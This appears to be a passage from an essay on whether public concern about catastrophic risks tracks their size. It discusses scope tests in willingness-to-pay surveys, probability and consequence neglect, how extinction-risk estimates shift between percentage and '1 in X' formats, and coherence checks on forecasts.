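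They mailed a visual aid to most of a group of Americans, then asked the whole group by telephone what they would pay for a side-impact air bag. An early version of the paper, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children’s Health Issues* (1999), describes the materials. One group received a sheet with 25,000 dots and a page explaining how large that number is (25,000 days is about 70 years). Two other groups received a linear or logarithmic scale of risks showing familiar dangers such as lightning and house fires. A fourth group received no aid. Within each group, some people heard that the air bag would reduce their yearly risk of dying in a crash by 5 in 100,000, and others heard 10 in 100,000.

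Nobody knows the right price for such an air bag, so Corso and her colleagues couldn't ask which aid brought people closest to it. They asked instead which aid brought the ratio of the payments closest to two. Hammitt's essay gives the results as they stood in October 1999:

| Visual aid | Median payment, smaller reduction | Median payment, larger reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
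| Linear scale | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

Without an aid, people offered almost the same amount for the smaller risk reduction as for the larger one. With the dots, offers were almost proportional to the size of the reduction. People who saw the dots offered less for the smaller reduction and more for the larger one, so the average of the two medians hardly changed, at $244 without an aid and about $233 with the dots. Anyone who claims to improve public concern should hope for this kind of result, in which people respond more to the size of the risk without offering more overall.

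The experiment was less conclusive than the table makes it look. Given the standard errors, the true ratio for the dots could plausibly be anything from about 1.3 to 2.9. In a direct comparison between the dots and no aid, the difference in slope just misses the usual level of significance (*p* ≈ 0.051). The linear scale failed the weak test in the 1999 analysis, but in the published paper it passed the weak test and failed the strong one. The logarithmic scale and the dots passed both tests in both versions.

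Sund tried a similar array in a postal survey of 1,400 Swedes, 43% of whom replied. He asked about a public programme to place more defibrillators in their municipality. Some people read that it would raise the share who survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital from 5% to 10%, and others read that it would raise it to 15%, twice the improvement. Some saw an array of 10,000 squares with 67 blacked out, one for each person who would have a cardiac arrest over ten years. Others saw a table where they could look up how many lives would be saved in a municipality the size of their own.

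Neither aid met even the weak standard. Among people who used the table, 73% would pay 500 kronor a year for the smaller improvement and 74% would pay it for the larger one. Among those who saw the squares, the share fell from 79% for the smaller improvement to 58% for the larger. When Sund asked people to name the most they would pay, those who saw the squares offered an average of 1,016 kronor for the smaller improvement and 543 for the larger.

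Swedes probably don't want fewer survivors. Each of these percentages comes from only 33 to 38 people, and the amounts people named no longer fell once Sund adjusted for age, income and other differences between the groups. But he found no sign of the increase that the weak standard requires. Sund suggests that some people may not have believed that survival could reach 15%. He also points out that an air bag protects its buyer, whereas the defibrillators were for everyone, so people might have left the cost to their neighbours or paid for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause.

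The array of dots worked well for car crashes and badly for cardiac arrests, so it isn't a proven tool for all dangers. Nobody has a good reason to assume that nuclear war would be more like a car crash than a cardiac arrest.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions* (Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,299 people in Poland about a drug that would prevent 1, 2 or 4 deaths from heart disease per 1,000 people over ten years. Everyone first saw the risk on a grid of 1,000 squares and answered three questions to check their understanding. They then made 12 choices, each between two versions of the drug at different prices and no drug. They valued going from one death prevented to four about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much as going from one to two. Strict proportionality would require three times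 as much. The shortfall wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level for any of the three price ranges used, so the answers may have been proportional.

### One person or two groups

The Polish respondents had an advantage over the Swedish ones because they saw several sizes of reduction side by side. Researchers call this an internal test. In an external test, such as Sund's, each person sees only one size, and researchers compare the averages of separate groups.

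External tests, which compare answers from separate groups, are harder to pass than internal tests, which compare one person's answers. Suppose a survey asks a woman what she would pay to reduce a risk by 5 in 100,000, and she says $200 more or less at random. If the next question is about 10 in 100,000, she may say $400 just to be consistent. Her answers would then be perfectly proportional, even though the first was arbitrary. Someone in a separate group who is asked only about 10 in 100,000 has no earlier answer to scale up, so she has to know already whether that is a large reduction.

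External tests are also closer to how people learn about dangers in real life. The woman who attended the lecture on nuclear war heard about one danger with one probability, and had no second war, ten times less likely, to compare it with. If she can rank risks correctly only when she sees them side by side, her everyday concern may still be unrelated to the size of the risk.

Failing an internal test is more worrying for the same reason. The 42% of British respondents who would pay the same for both buses could see both numbers. An internal test can also show which individuals respond to size, while an external test only compares group averages, which a few very large offers can raise.

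Surveys often pass external tests when the subject isn't a small probability. Richard Carson, an economist who defends the method, counted 31 studies up to 1997 that met the weak standard with separate groups and 4 that didn't. Sund notes that many of these studies weren't about health risks, where the failures are concentrated.

If small probabilities are hard to understand, people who are good with numbers should give more proportional answers. Andersson and Svensson gave 200 Swedish students five minutes to answer 17 questions on probability, logic and arithmetic, then asked what they would pay for a safer bus. Each student valued two reductions in risk, one 1.5 times as large as the other. Students with higher scores gave more proportional answers, and skill with probability helped more than skill with computation. This suggests that confusion is part of the reason willingness to pay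 rises too little with the size of the reduction. However, among people who saw the squares in Sund's survey, willingness to pay for the larger improvement fell most among the more educated, who should have been less confused.

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell which chemical plants were safer when given each plant's chance of a serious accident, along with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. They conclude that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, particularly other scenarios whose level of risk they already have a feel for. The psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of "evaluability" explains why. A number has little influence on a judgment if people can't tell whether it is high or low.

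This explanation fits the external tests well, since "5 in 100,000" is nearly meaningless by itself. It fits the air-bag results less well. Only the two scales showed people lightning and house fires for comparison, but the people who saw the dots came closest to proportionality.

### Vivid harms and small probabilities

Emotion may also be a cause. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "probability neglect", which it credits to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others, for attending only to how bad an outcome would be and not to how likely it is. If strong feelings cause this, people's answers should change less with probability for frightening harms than for dull ones.

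*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people said what they would pay to avoid either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median payment rose only from $7 to $10. Both increases were far below the 99-fold rise that proportionality requires, but the increase for the shock was much smaller.

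Zeckhauser and Sunstein tested the same idea with law students and arsenic in drinking water. They asked each student for the most she would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Some students read only that it was a cancer risk. Others read that the cancer was very gruesome and painful and would eat away at the internal organs. These were the answers at Harvard:

| Cancer risk | Plain description, mean (median) | Vivid description, mean (median) |
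|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

With the plain description, students paid about four times as much on average to remove the risk that was ten times as large. With the vivid description, the averages were nearly equal, and the median was lower for the larger risk. An earlier round at the University of Chicago showed a similar pattern. The medians there were $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one with the plain description, and $100 for both with the vivid one.

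A more painful cancer might justify a higher payment, but the extra pain is the same at either probability, so it should raise both payments by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. At Harvard, the vivid words more than tripled the average payment for the smaller risk and hardly changed the payment for the larger one. A lecture that describes burns and radiation sickness in detail could likewise raise concern most about the smallest risks.

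The evidence for this is thin, because the four Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that their Chicago sample was also too small for firm conclusions. The answer sheet may also have reduced the difference between the answers for the two risks. Students chose from fixed amounts, and the lowest above zero was $25 and the highest "$800 or more". A student who wanted to pay $5 for the smaller risk couldn't say so, and neither could one who wanted to pay $100 for the smaller risk and $1,000 for the larger. The fixed amounts can't explain why the vivid description made a difference, though, since everyone had the same options.

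Anger may work in the same way as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a study by Peter Sandman and two co-authors that described the same risk either as radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements, or as radiation from nuclear waste. The researchers measured how threatened people felt and whether they intended to act. A tenfold difference in risk had a significant effect for radon but none for nuclear waste. Comparing how steeply concern rises with risk across different hazards raises further problems, but this result at least suggests that worry, like payment, can stay flat as risk increases.

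### From chances to numbers of deaths

All these experiments varied a probability. Catastrophes also differ in how many people they kill. If concern should depend on probability times harm, as is commonly held, then ten times as many deaths should affect concern as much as ten times the probability.

Some well-known results suggest that people's concern doesn't grow in step with the size of the risk. In 1993 William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. Different groups read that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and they offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had argued the year before that such answers reflect the moral satisfaction of giving to a good cause, which is much the same whether the cause is large or small.

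Carson and others replied that the bird survey was badly designed. The researchers had recruited people in a shopping mall and described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably see little difference between these percentages. The objection is good, but it depends on people having cared about something other than the number of birds, and surveys about human deaths could have the same problem.

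Berger and colleagues call failing to consider the size of the harm "consequence neglect", and they think it is most likely for dangers that people have never experienced and find hard to imagine. Their example is a large asteroid impact, for which they quote a chance of between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million a year. People hear these odds and stop thinking about the risk, but if such an impact killed all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be between 80 and 160 a year.

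Probability neglect makes people worry too much about vivid but very unlikely dangers, while consequence neglect makes them worry too little about unlikely dangers that could kill everyone. People with either bias could give the same answer to every question on a scope test.

Human extinction is the largest possible number of deaths, and people's views of it are more complicated than simple neglect. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people in Britain and the United States a question that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third.

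The majority's answer need not reflect insensitivity to scope, because anyone who simply counts deaths should agree with it. In a population of eight billion, losing 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Extinction is much worse than the death of 80% only if it matters that no one will be born afterwards. More people judged extinction to be much worse when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and more still when the survivors could look forward to an extremely good future.

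### Error or value?

The prompt about long-term consequences improved people's judgment if they cared about future generations but had forgotten to consider them. If they had already considered future generations and thought that people who will never exist lose nothing, the prompt only pressured them to change their minds. A scope test can't distinguish these cases because it records only people's answers, not their reasons.

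The same doubt arises about payment, and economists have several defences of answers that aren't proportional. The simplest is that people have limited budgets. If 2,000 birds are worth $80 to someone, a proportional answer for 200,000 birds would be $8,000, which few people could spare for birds. But a limited budget can't explain why people valued 20,000 birds no more than 2,000. It explains the bus passengers' answers even less well, because they would have had to pay only another £100 or so for their answers to be proportional.

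Another defence is that additional units can be worth less than earlier ones, or even nothing. Andersson and Svensson mention people who would rather save 300 wolves than 800, presumably because they want some wolves but not too many. Such answers would fail the weak test without being mistaken. This defence is reasonable for wolves and perhaps for birds, where a person may care mostly about whether the species survives. It is much less convincing for a person's own chance of dying because, as long as the payments are small, a reduction from 27 to 26 in 10,000 benefits her almost exactly as much as a reduction from 28 to 27.

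Hammitt considers someone who disagrees because she treats any risk up to 27 in 10,000 as zero. She would pay to reduce a risk from 28 to 27 in 10,000, but nothing to reduce it further. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, allows such thresholds, but Hammitt finds them ad hoc. They could also produce the opposite pattern, in which a person ignores a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and pays for one of 2 in 10,000, so they don't explain why the errors in the surveys nearly always go in the same direction.

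A better defence is that people may not believe the numbers. If a survey says that a device will double the reduction in risk, a respondent who thinks from experience that such devices never work as well as advertised might expect an improvement of only 20% and pay 20% more. Her payment would be proportional to the benefit she expects, but the researchers would record a failure of scope sensitivity. This could easily happen with catastrophes, where people have good reason to doubt any probability they are given.

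Carson objected to the strong standard at the workshop where Hammitt presented his essay. According to the Environmental Law Institute, he said that proportionality follows from the textbook model but not from every model, and that evidence from real markets is either missing or inconsistent with it. He thought proportionality "nice but not essential", but he would be disturbed if people paid no more for larger risk reductions than for smaller ones.

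Hammitt admitted that other models exist but was troubled by their implications. If payments really didn't grow with the size of the risk reduction, it would seem better to divide every safety improvement into small parts. In the air-bag survey, the median payment without a visual aid was $256 for a reduction of 10 in 100,000 and $232 for a reduction of 5 in 100,000. Taken at face value, this means the larger reduction would be worth $464 if the government introduced it in two halves, a conclusion few people would defend once they noticed it.

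If a person's concern doesn't vary with the size of a small change in her own risk of death, she has usually made a mistake, or doesn't believe or understand the numbers. Concern that doesn't vary with the number of deaths, birds or wolves may instead reflect her values. One way to find out is to show people both of their answers and ask whether they want to keep them. Someone who is embarrassed to have offered the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 probably made a mistake, while someone who explains that she wanted to protect the species did not.

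### Ratios and levels

If everyone who saw the dots had offered ten times as much for the air bag, the medians would have been $1,590 and $3,060 instead of $159 and $306, but the ratio would still have been 1.93. The implied value per statistical life would have risen from about $3 million to about $30 million. A scope test gives the same result in both cases because it checks how a person's answers relate to each other, not whether they are the right size. Hammitt therefore calls near-proportionality necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer.

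Scope tests can still detect alarm that adds the same amount to every estimate, because it reduces the ratio between them. Tom estimated the chance of floods at 40% for riverside towns and 2.5% for the others, a ratio of 16. When Ines added 20 percentage points to each estimate, the ratio fell to 2.7. But if a lecture made Tom double his estimates, to 80% and 5%, the ratio would still be 16, so a scope test wouldn't detect the alarm even though his estimates would be twice as high as they should be.

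A flat pattern of answers also doesn't show which answer is wrong. The Harvard students who read the vivid description offered an average of $211 to remove a risk of 1 in a million and $250 to remove one of 1 in 100,000. We could make these amounts proportional to the risks either by reducing the $211 to $25 or by raising the $250 to $2,110.

To choose between them, we need evidence from outside the survey. Wages provide some for ordinary risks, because workers in dangerous jobs earn more than similar workers in safer ones. Hammitt's example is an extra $500 a year for an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, which again gives $5 million per statistical life. At that rate, removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 would be worth $50 and removing a risk of 1 in a million would be worth $5, so the students offered too much in both cases, unless cancer is many times worse than a fatal accident at work. No labour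 market pays people to accept a higher chance of nuclear war or human extinction, so we need other evidence to set the level of concern for those dangers.

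## Should an estimate survive a change in how the question is asked?

A 5% chance is the same as a 1 in 20 chance, so someone with a definite view of a danger should give matching answers whether a researcher asks her for a percentage or to complete "1 in X". Comparing answers across these ways of asking, called elicitation formats, tests whether the level of a person's estimates is stable, which a scope test can't do. When the question was about human extinction, the answers in two formats differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

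### One danger, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey of 912 college graduates alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked them for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts, so they looked reasonable.

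In a follow-up survey, the institute changed how it asked the questions, using respondents from the same sample. It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in her life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Danger | Median percentage | Median "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
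|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. Anyone who thinks concern should be proportional to probability times harm would draw opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

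AI's share of the total extinction risk changed much less. By a rough comparison of medians, it was 40% in the percentage format and 50% in the other format. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of this share but almost no stable idea of how large the total risk is. Two questions are too few to be sure of this, particularly as one danger is part of the other.

### Two changes at once

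The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it can't show which of them lowered the answers. An experiment that separated them would need four randomly chosen groups, and the institute's surveys supply only two:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | ? |
| "1 in X" | ? | 1 in 15 million |

If only the scale matters, people who see the examples and answer in percentages should still say about 5%. If only the examples matter, they should say about 0.0000067%, or 1 in 15 million, and people who complete "1 in X" without examples should say about 1 in 20.

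Both empty cells need to be filled because the two changes might strengthen each other's effects. Suppose the median was 0.5% when people saw examples and answered in percentages, and 1 in 10,000 when they saw no examples and answered as "1 in X". The examples alone would have lowered the answers by one power of ten, and the scale alone by 2.7. The whole drop was 5.9 powers of ten, so the remaining 2.2 would come from combining the two changes, perhaps because people imitate tiny numbers more readily when the answer box makes them easy to write.

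Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the tournament's results, disagreed about whether the scale or the examples mattered more. One expected most of the effect to remain with very few examples, while another thought a long list of rare events would have more influence than the scale. The second commenter proposed a good test, in which some people would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others would see "1 in X" examples of fairly common things, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident.

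The order of the questions also matters, because the respondents gave percentages first and completed "1 in X" later. Some of the change might be explained by the passage of time or by thinking about the question again. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, describe a better design for a different pair of formats. They recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys, and each person answered the same two sets of forecasting questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats reversed. If half the people start with each format, researchers can separate the effect of the format from the effect of answering a second time.

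### Why would the answers differ so much?

One explanation is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number they have just seen. The rarest example the institute reports is the newborn president, at 1 in 10 million, and the median answers were only 1.5 and 3 times rarer. Many people may have looked down the list, decided that extinction was less likely than anything on it, and chosen a slightly lower probability. If so, a list that ended at 1 in 1,000 would have produced much higher estimates.

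Percentages may anchor people too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that we usually see percentages for events with a chance of between 5% and 95%, as in an election, and odds such as "1 in a million" when we read about lotteries. On this view, each format suggests a range of normal answers before the person has thought about the danger.

Rounding probably contributed less. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0000067% but didn't want to write zero might write 1%, which is 150,000 times too high. But a median of 5% means at least half the respondents wrote 5% or more, and people who thought extinction was almost impossible had no reason to round up that far.

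The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that people sometimes answer "50%" because they use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". Such answers would raise the median. If one respondent in five did this and everyone else gave a lower number, the overall median would be the 62.5th percentile of the other respondents' answers instead of the 50th. That could raise the median from 3% to 5%, say, but if most of the others had written tiny numbers, the median would still be tiny. The coin in the list of examples may also have reminded people what 1 in 2 means and stopped them from using it to express ignorance.

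People may also have had no number in mind. Someone might believe only that extinction is possible but unlikely, which is a sensible opinion and fits both 5% and 1 in 15 million. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as 0% to 33%. A person with this opinion has to invent a number when asked for one in a survey, and she'll probably look for one that feels suitably small.

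How small a risk feels depends on the format. According to the review by Schneider and colleagues, people generally find a risk less threatening when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20". To convey the same feeling in the second format, they would have to choose a lower probability, and the survey's estimates did change in that direction. But the difference in feeling between 5% and 1 in 20 is slight, so it can't explain a change by a factor of 750,000.

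Anchoring and the lack of a settled belief together best explain the results. A list of rare events can greatly change the probability people give for extinction if they have never formed an estimate, but it wouldn't persuade many people that a coin has a 1 in 15 million chance of landing tails, because they already know the answer.

Asking the question may create the concern it is supposed to measure. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament (the XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) describe a "Heisenberg effect" in which people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but treat one as much larger than it is when asked to think about it.

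Some people may also have misread the scale. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A frightened respondent who made this mistake would have typed a very large X to express her fear. The examples should have prevented most such errors, but a researcher could easily check by asking everyone which of two "1 in X" risks is greater.

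### Are experts immune?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the dangers and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that the effect could be far smaller than for the public and still matter a lot. If it were a thousandfold for experts, specialists who say 2% when asked for a percentage might say 1 in 50,000 in the other format.

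The tournament's materials may have anchored its participants. The materials included seven earlier estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median estimate was later 3%. The experts may have agreed with the earlier estimates for good reasons, but nobody can tell whether they were anchored without a comparison group that never saw those estimates.

Specialists in other fields do have trouble with response scales. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from medical experts. The researchers first asked them to mark their estimates on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with so little guidance and seemed to space their marks to make the line look attractive. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics.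 The experts found this very hard, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands and they had not seen enough such patients. A third method, based on choices between lotteries, took too long. Knowing a subject well therefore doesn't guarantee an ability to put numbers on it.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that estimates can change with the wording of the question. According to the *FAQ* on its expert surveys, AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two framings for questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Under the "fixed-years" framing, researchers state how likely a milestone is by a given year. Under the "fixed-probabilities" framing, they state the year by which it has a given probability. The two should produce the same forecast, but the fixed-years framing has tended to produce later dates.

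In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different random group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Presumably the more specific wording raised the estimates by bringing a frightening story to mind.

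Wording therefore affects AI researchers' estimates too, although a factor of two is tiny compared with the gap in the public survey. But both groups answered in percentages, so the comparison can't show how researchers would respond to a change of scale.

### Looking for a better format

In a 2023 post, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed testing whether people can compare tiny probabilities. They planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the correct answer. They also planned to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a danger is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, suggested asking people first to choose a range that covers one power of ten, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and only then to give an exact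 figure.

Karger and colleagues had earlier proposed two other methods. In one, the researcher fixes the probability and the forecaster supplies the outcome. She might state how many deaths a pandemic would have to cause before she considered it less than 1% likely, and then less than 0.1% likely. In the other, the forecaster breaks the danger into steps and estimates the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened. If she gives a 10% chance of a war, a 5% chance that such a war becomes nuclear and a 1% chance that a nuclear war kills everyone, her estimates imply a 0.005% chance of extinction by this route, or 1 in 20,000, though she never had to estimate a probability below 1%.

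Each of these formats influences the answer. A comparison with lightning makes people start from a very small number, and people who are unsure may pick the middle of a list of powers of ten. When a danger is broken into steps, the result depends on the number of steps. Someone who is unsure about each step and answers 60% every time gets 4.7% after six steps and 0.6% after ten.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

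Researchers could compare formats by asking about events with known frequencies, but they would need common events as well as rare ones. If "1 in X" gives more accurate answers than percentages for the chance of dying from lightning, the reason may be that it lowers every answer, which helps when the right answer is 1 in 300,000 but hurts when it is 1 in 30. Even a format that worked for both would be less certain to work for extinction, which people have never experienced.

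### What disagreement and agreement prove

If a person gives both 5% and 1 in 15 million as the probability of the same event at the same time, at least one answer is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, and averaging them doesn't help because the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, more than 400 times lower.

The lower answer also looks wrong, which is a reason not to dismiss the 5% as an accident of the percentage scale. If a large asteroid hits the Earth once in 50 to 100 million years, as Berger and colleagues report, the chance of an impact by 2100 is between about 1 in 640,000 and 1 in 1.3 million. This is 12 to 23 times the median answer for extinction from all causes. That answer could be right only if the great majority of such impacts left survivors and every other danger, including nuclear war and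 engineered viruses, added almost nothing to the risk. This doesn't show that 5% is correct, and the true probability could easily lie between the two figures.

The choice between them can affect policy. Karger and colleagues mention that policymakers might respond only to risks above some threshold, such as 1%. A government that followed this rule and relied on public opinion would act on extinction risk or ignore it depending on which format its pollsters used. The institute notes that some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat a tiny probability as a larger one when forecasters can't reliably tell the two apart. That may be wise for a government choosing policies, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

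Agreement between formats is harder to interpret than disagreement. Someone who has just answered 5% may remember it and convert it to 1 in 20, which shows only that they can do the arithmetic. Waiting several weeks and asking other questions in between would make this less likely. An external test, which gives each format to a separate random group, would rule it out but could hide disagreements. If half the people would give higher answers as percentages and the other half would give higher answers as "1 in X", the medians could match even though no individual's answers would.

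### The gap as a measure of improvement

A lecture that helps people form a real opinion about a danger should bring their answers in different formats closer together. We can measure this with the gap in powers of ten:

$$G=\log_{10}(p)-\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{X}\right)=\log_{10}(pX)$$

Here *p* is the answer to the percentage question, written as a fraction (0.05 for 5%), and *X* is the answer to the other question. A gap of 0 means the answers match, and a gap of 3 means the percentage is a thousand times higher. In the public survey, the gap between the two medians was 5.9 for extinction and 5.8 for extinction caused by AI.

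Suppose that, before the lecture, the woman who put the chance of nuclear war in the next fifty years at 1% would have written 1 in a million in the other format. The table shows how three lectures might affect her answers. The midpoint is halfway between her two answers in powers of ten and is a rough measure of their level.

| | Percentage | "1 in X" | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lecture | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
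| After practice with small probabilities | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 3,200 |
| After a frightening film | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After a talk repeating "10%, or 1 in 10" | 10% | 1 in 10 | 0 | 1 in 10 |

The film makes both answers ten times higher and leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so it has raised her alarm without making her opinion any more definite. The practice session lowers the probability she gives as a percentage and raises the one she gives as "1 in X", so two researchers who had each used only one of these formats would disagree about whether it had made her more or less concerned.

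The talk leaves the smallest gap between the woman's answers, but she may only have memorised a number. Researchers should therefore also measure the gap for dangers the lecturer never mentioned, such as a severe pandemic. Those answers should also move closer together if she has learned how to think about small probabilities, but not if she has only memorised a number for nuclear war.

A control group that hears no lecture should answer the same questions at the same times, because people may become more consistent merely from answering twice. It would also help to ask some people the same question twice in the same format. If their answers typically differ by half a power of ten, a gap of that size between formats is probably noise. Because gaps can be positive or negative, researchers should take the median of their absolute values so that opposite gaps don't cancel out.

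Answers of 0% cause more trouble because zero has no logarithm. Suppose someone writes 0% and 1 in 15 million, which are consistent if she rounded the first. If the researchers replace the zero with 0.5%, the highest figure she might have rounded down to zero, her gap is 4.9. If they replace it with 0.00001%, her gap is 0.2. They could make a lecture look more or less successful by choosing the replacement after seeing the results. They should choose it beforehand or, better still, let people enter decimals and ask anyone who writes zero whether she means that the event is impossible.

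## Are people whose judgments are consistent also more accurate?

People can contradict themselves across questions as well as across formats. The woman would do so if she gave nuclear war a lower chance in the next hundred years than in the next fifty. Coherence tests check for such contradictions. They would be a very useful substitute for checking estimates against outcomes if people who passed them also tended to make more accurate estimates, but psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether these people do.

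### Checks that need no outcomes

Each check comes from a rule of probability. These are the most useful ones for catastrophes:

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 5% for a nuclear war this century, 90% for none |
| If two causes can't both occur, their chances add up to the chance of either | 2% for one cause, 3% for the other, 2% for either |
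| A longer period is at least as risky as a shorter one within it | 10% for the next fifty years, 5% for the next hundred |
| Two events together are no likelier than each one alone | 3% for a war between two powers, 4% for such a war that turns nuclear |
| The chance of two events together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens | 10% for a war, 5% that such a war turns nuclear, 2% for both |

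*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such rules. It measures a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. A set of answers fails if the violation is at least 0.01, which is roughly the result of giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

That threshold is sensible for elections but much too loose for catastrophes. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001% and the chance of no catastrophe at 99.9%. The second answer implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a hundred times the first. By Paleka and colleagues' formula, the violation is only about 0.0008, well within the threshold. To catch such errors, a researcher needs a far stricter threshold or has to compare the two implied chances of catastrophe as a ratio.

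### The nearest coherent answers

Coherence and accuracy are mathematically linked. For every incoherent set of estimates, there is a coherent set that gets a better total score whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti discovered this for squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for any continuous proper scoring rule in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

Suppose Nora gives a 2% chance that the next fifty years will bring a nuclear war that starts by accident, 3% for one that starts on purpose, and 2% for either. To keep things simple, assume that there will be at most one war and that it must start in one of these two ways. Her first two answers add up to 5%, which is three percentage points more than the third. The nearest coherent set divides this excess equally among the three answers, so the causes fall to 1% and 2% and "either" rises to 3%. This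 is what happens to the sum of her three squared errors:

| Outcome | Original answers (2%, 3%, 2%) | Corrected answers (1%, 2%, 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| War by accident | 1.9217 | 1.9214 |
| War on purpose | 1.9017 | 1.9014 |

The correction lowers her total by 0.0003 in every case. To see why, treat her three answers as a point in space. Each possible outcome is also a point, such as (0, 0, 0) for no war and (1, 0, 1) for a war by accident. The coherent answers are all the weighted averages of the three outcome points, which form a flat triangle. Nora's point is off the triangle, and moving it straight to the nearest point on the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. In symbols, if *x* is the original point, *π* the nearest coherent one and *y* any outcome,

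$$\lVert y-\pi\rVert^2\le\lVert y-x\rVert^2-\lVert \pi-x\rVert^2$$

The gain is therefore at least the squared distance between the old and new answers, which here is 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003.

Nora's gain from coherence is real but very small. The earlier gain of 0.07 from saying 70% instead of 60% for the winner of an election is more than 200 times as large. If the true chances were 10% for an accident and 20% for a deliberate war, replacing her corrected answers with those chances would lower her expected total by another 0.113, almost 400 times her gain from coherence.

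The guarantee applies only to the total, so single answers can get worse. If there is no war, Nora's original 2% for "either" was better than the revised 3%. The guarantee also doesn't cover every way of making estimates coherent. Nora might keep her estimates for the two causes and raise "either" to 5%, as most people probably would once they noticed the mistake. Her estimates would then be coherent, but if no war happened, her total would worsen from 0.0017 to 0.0038.

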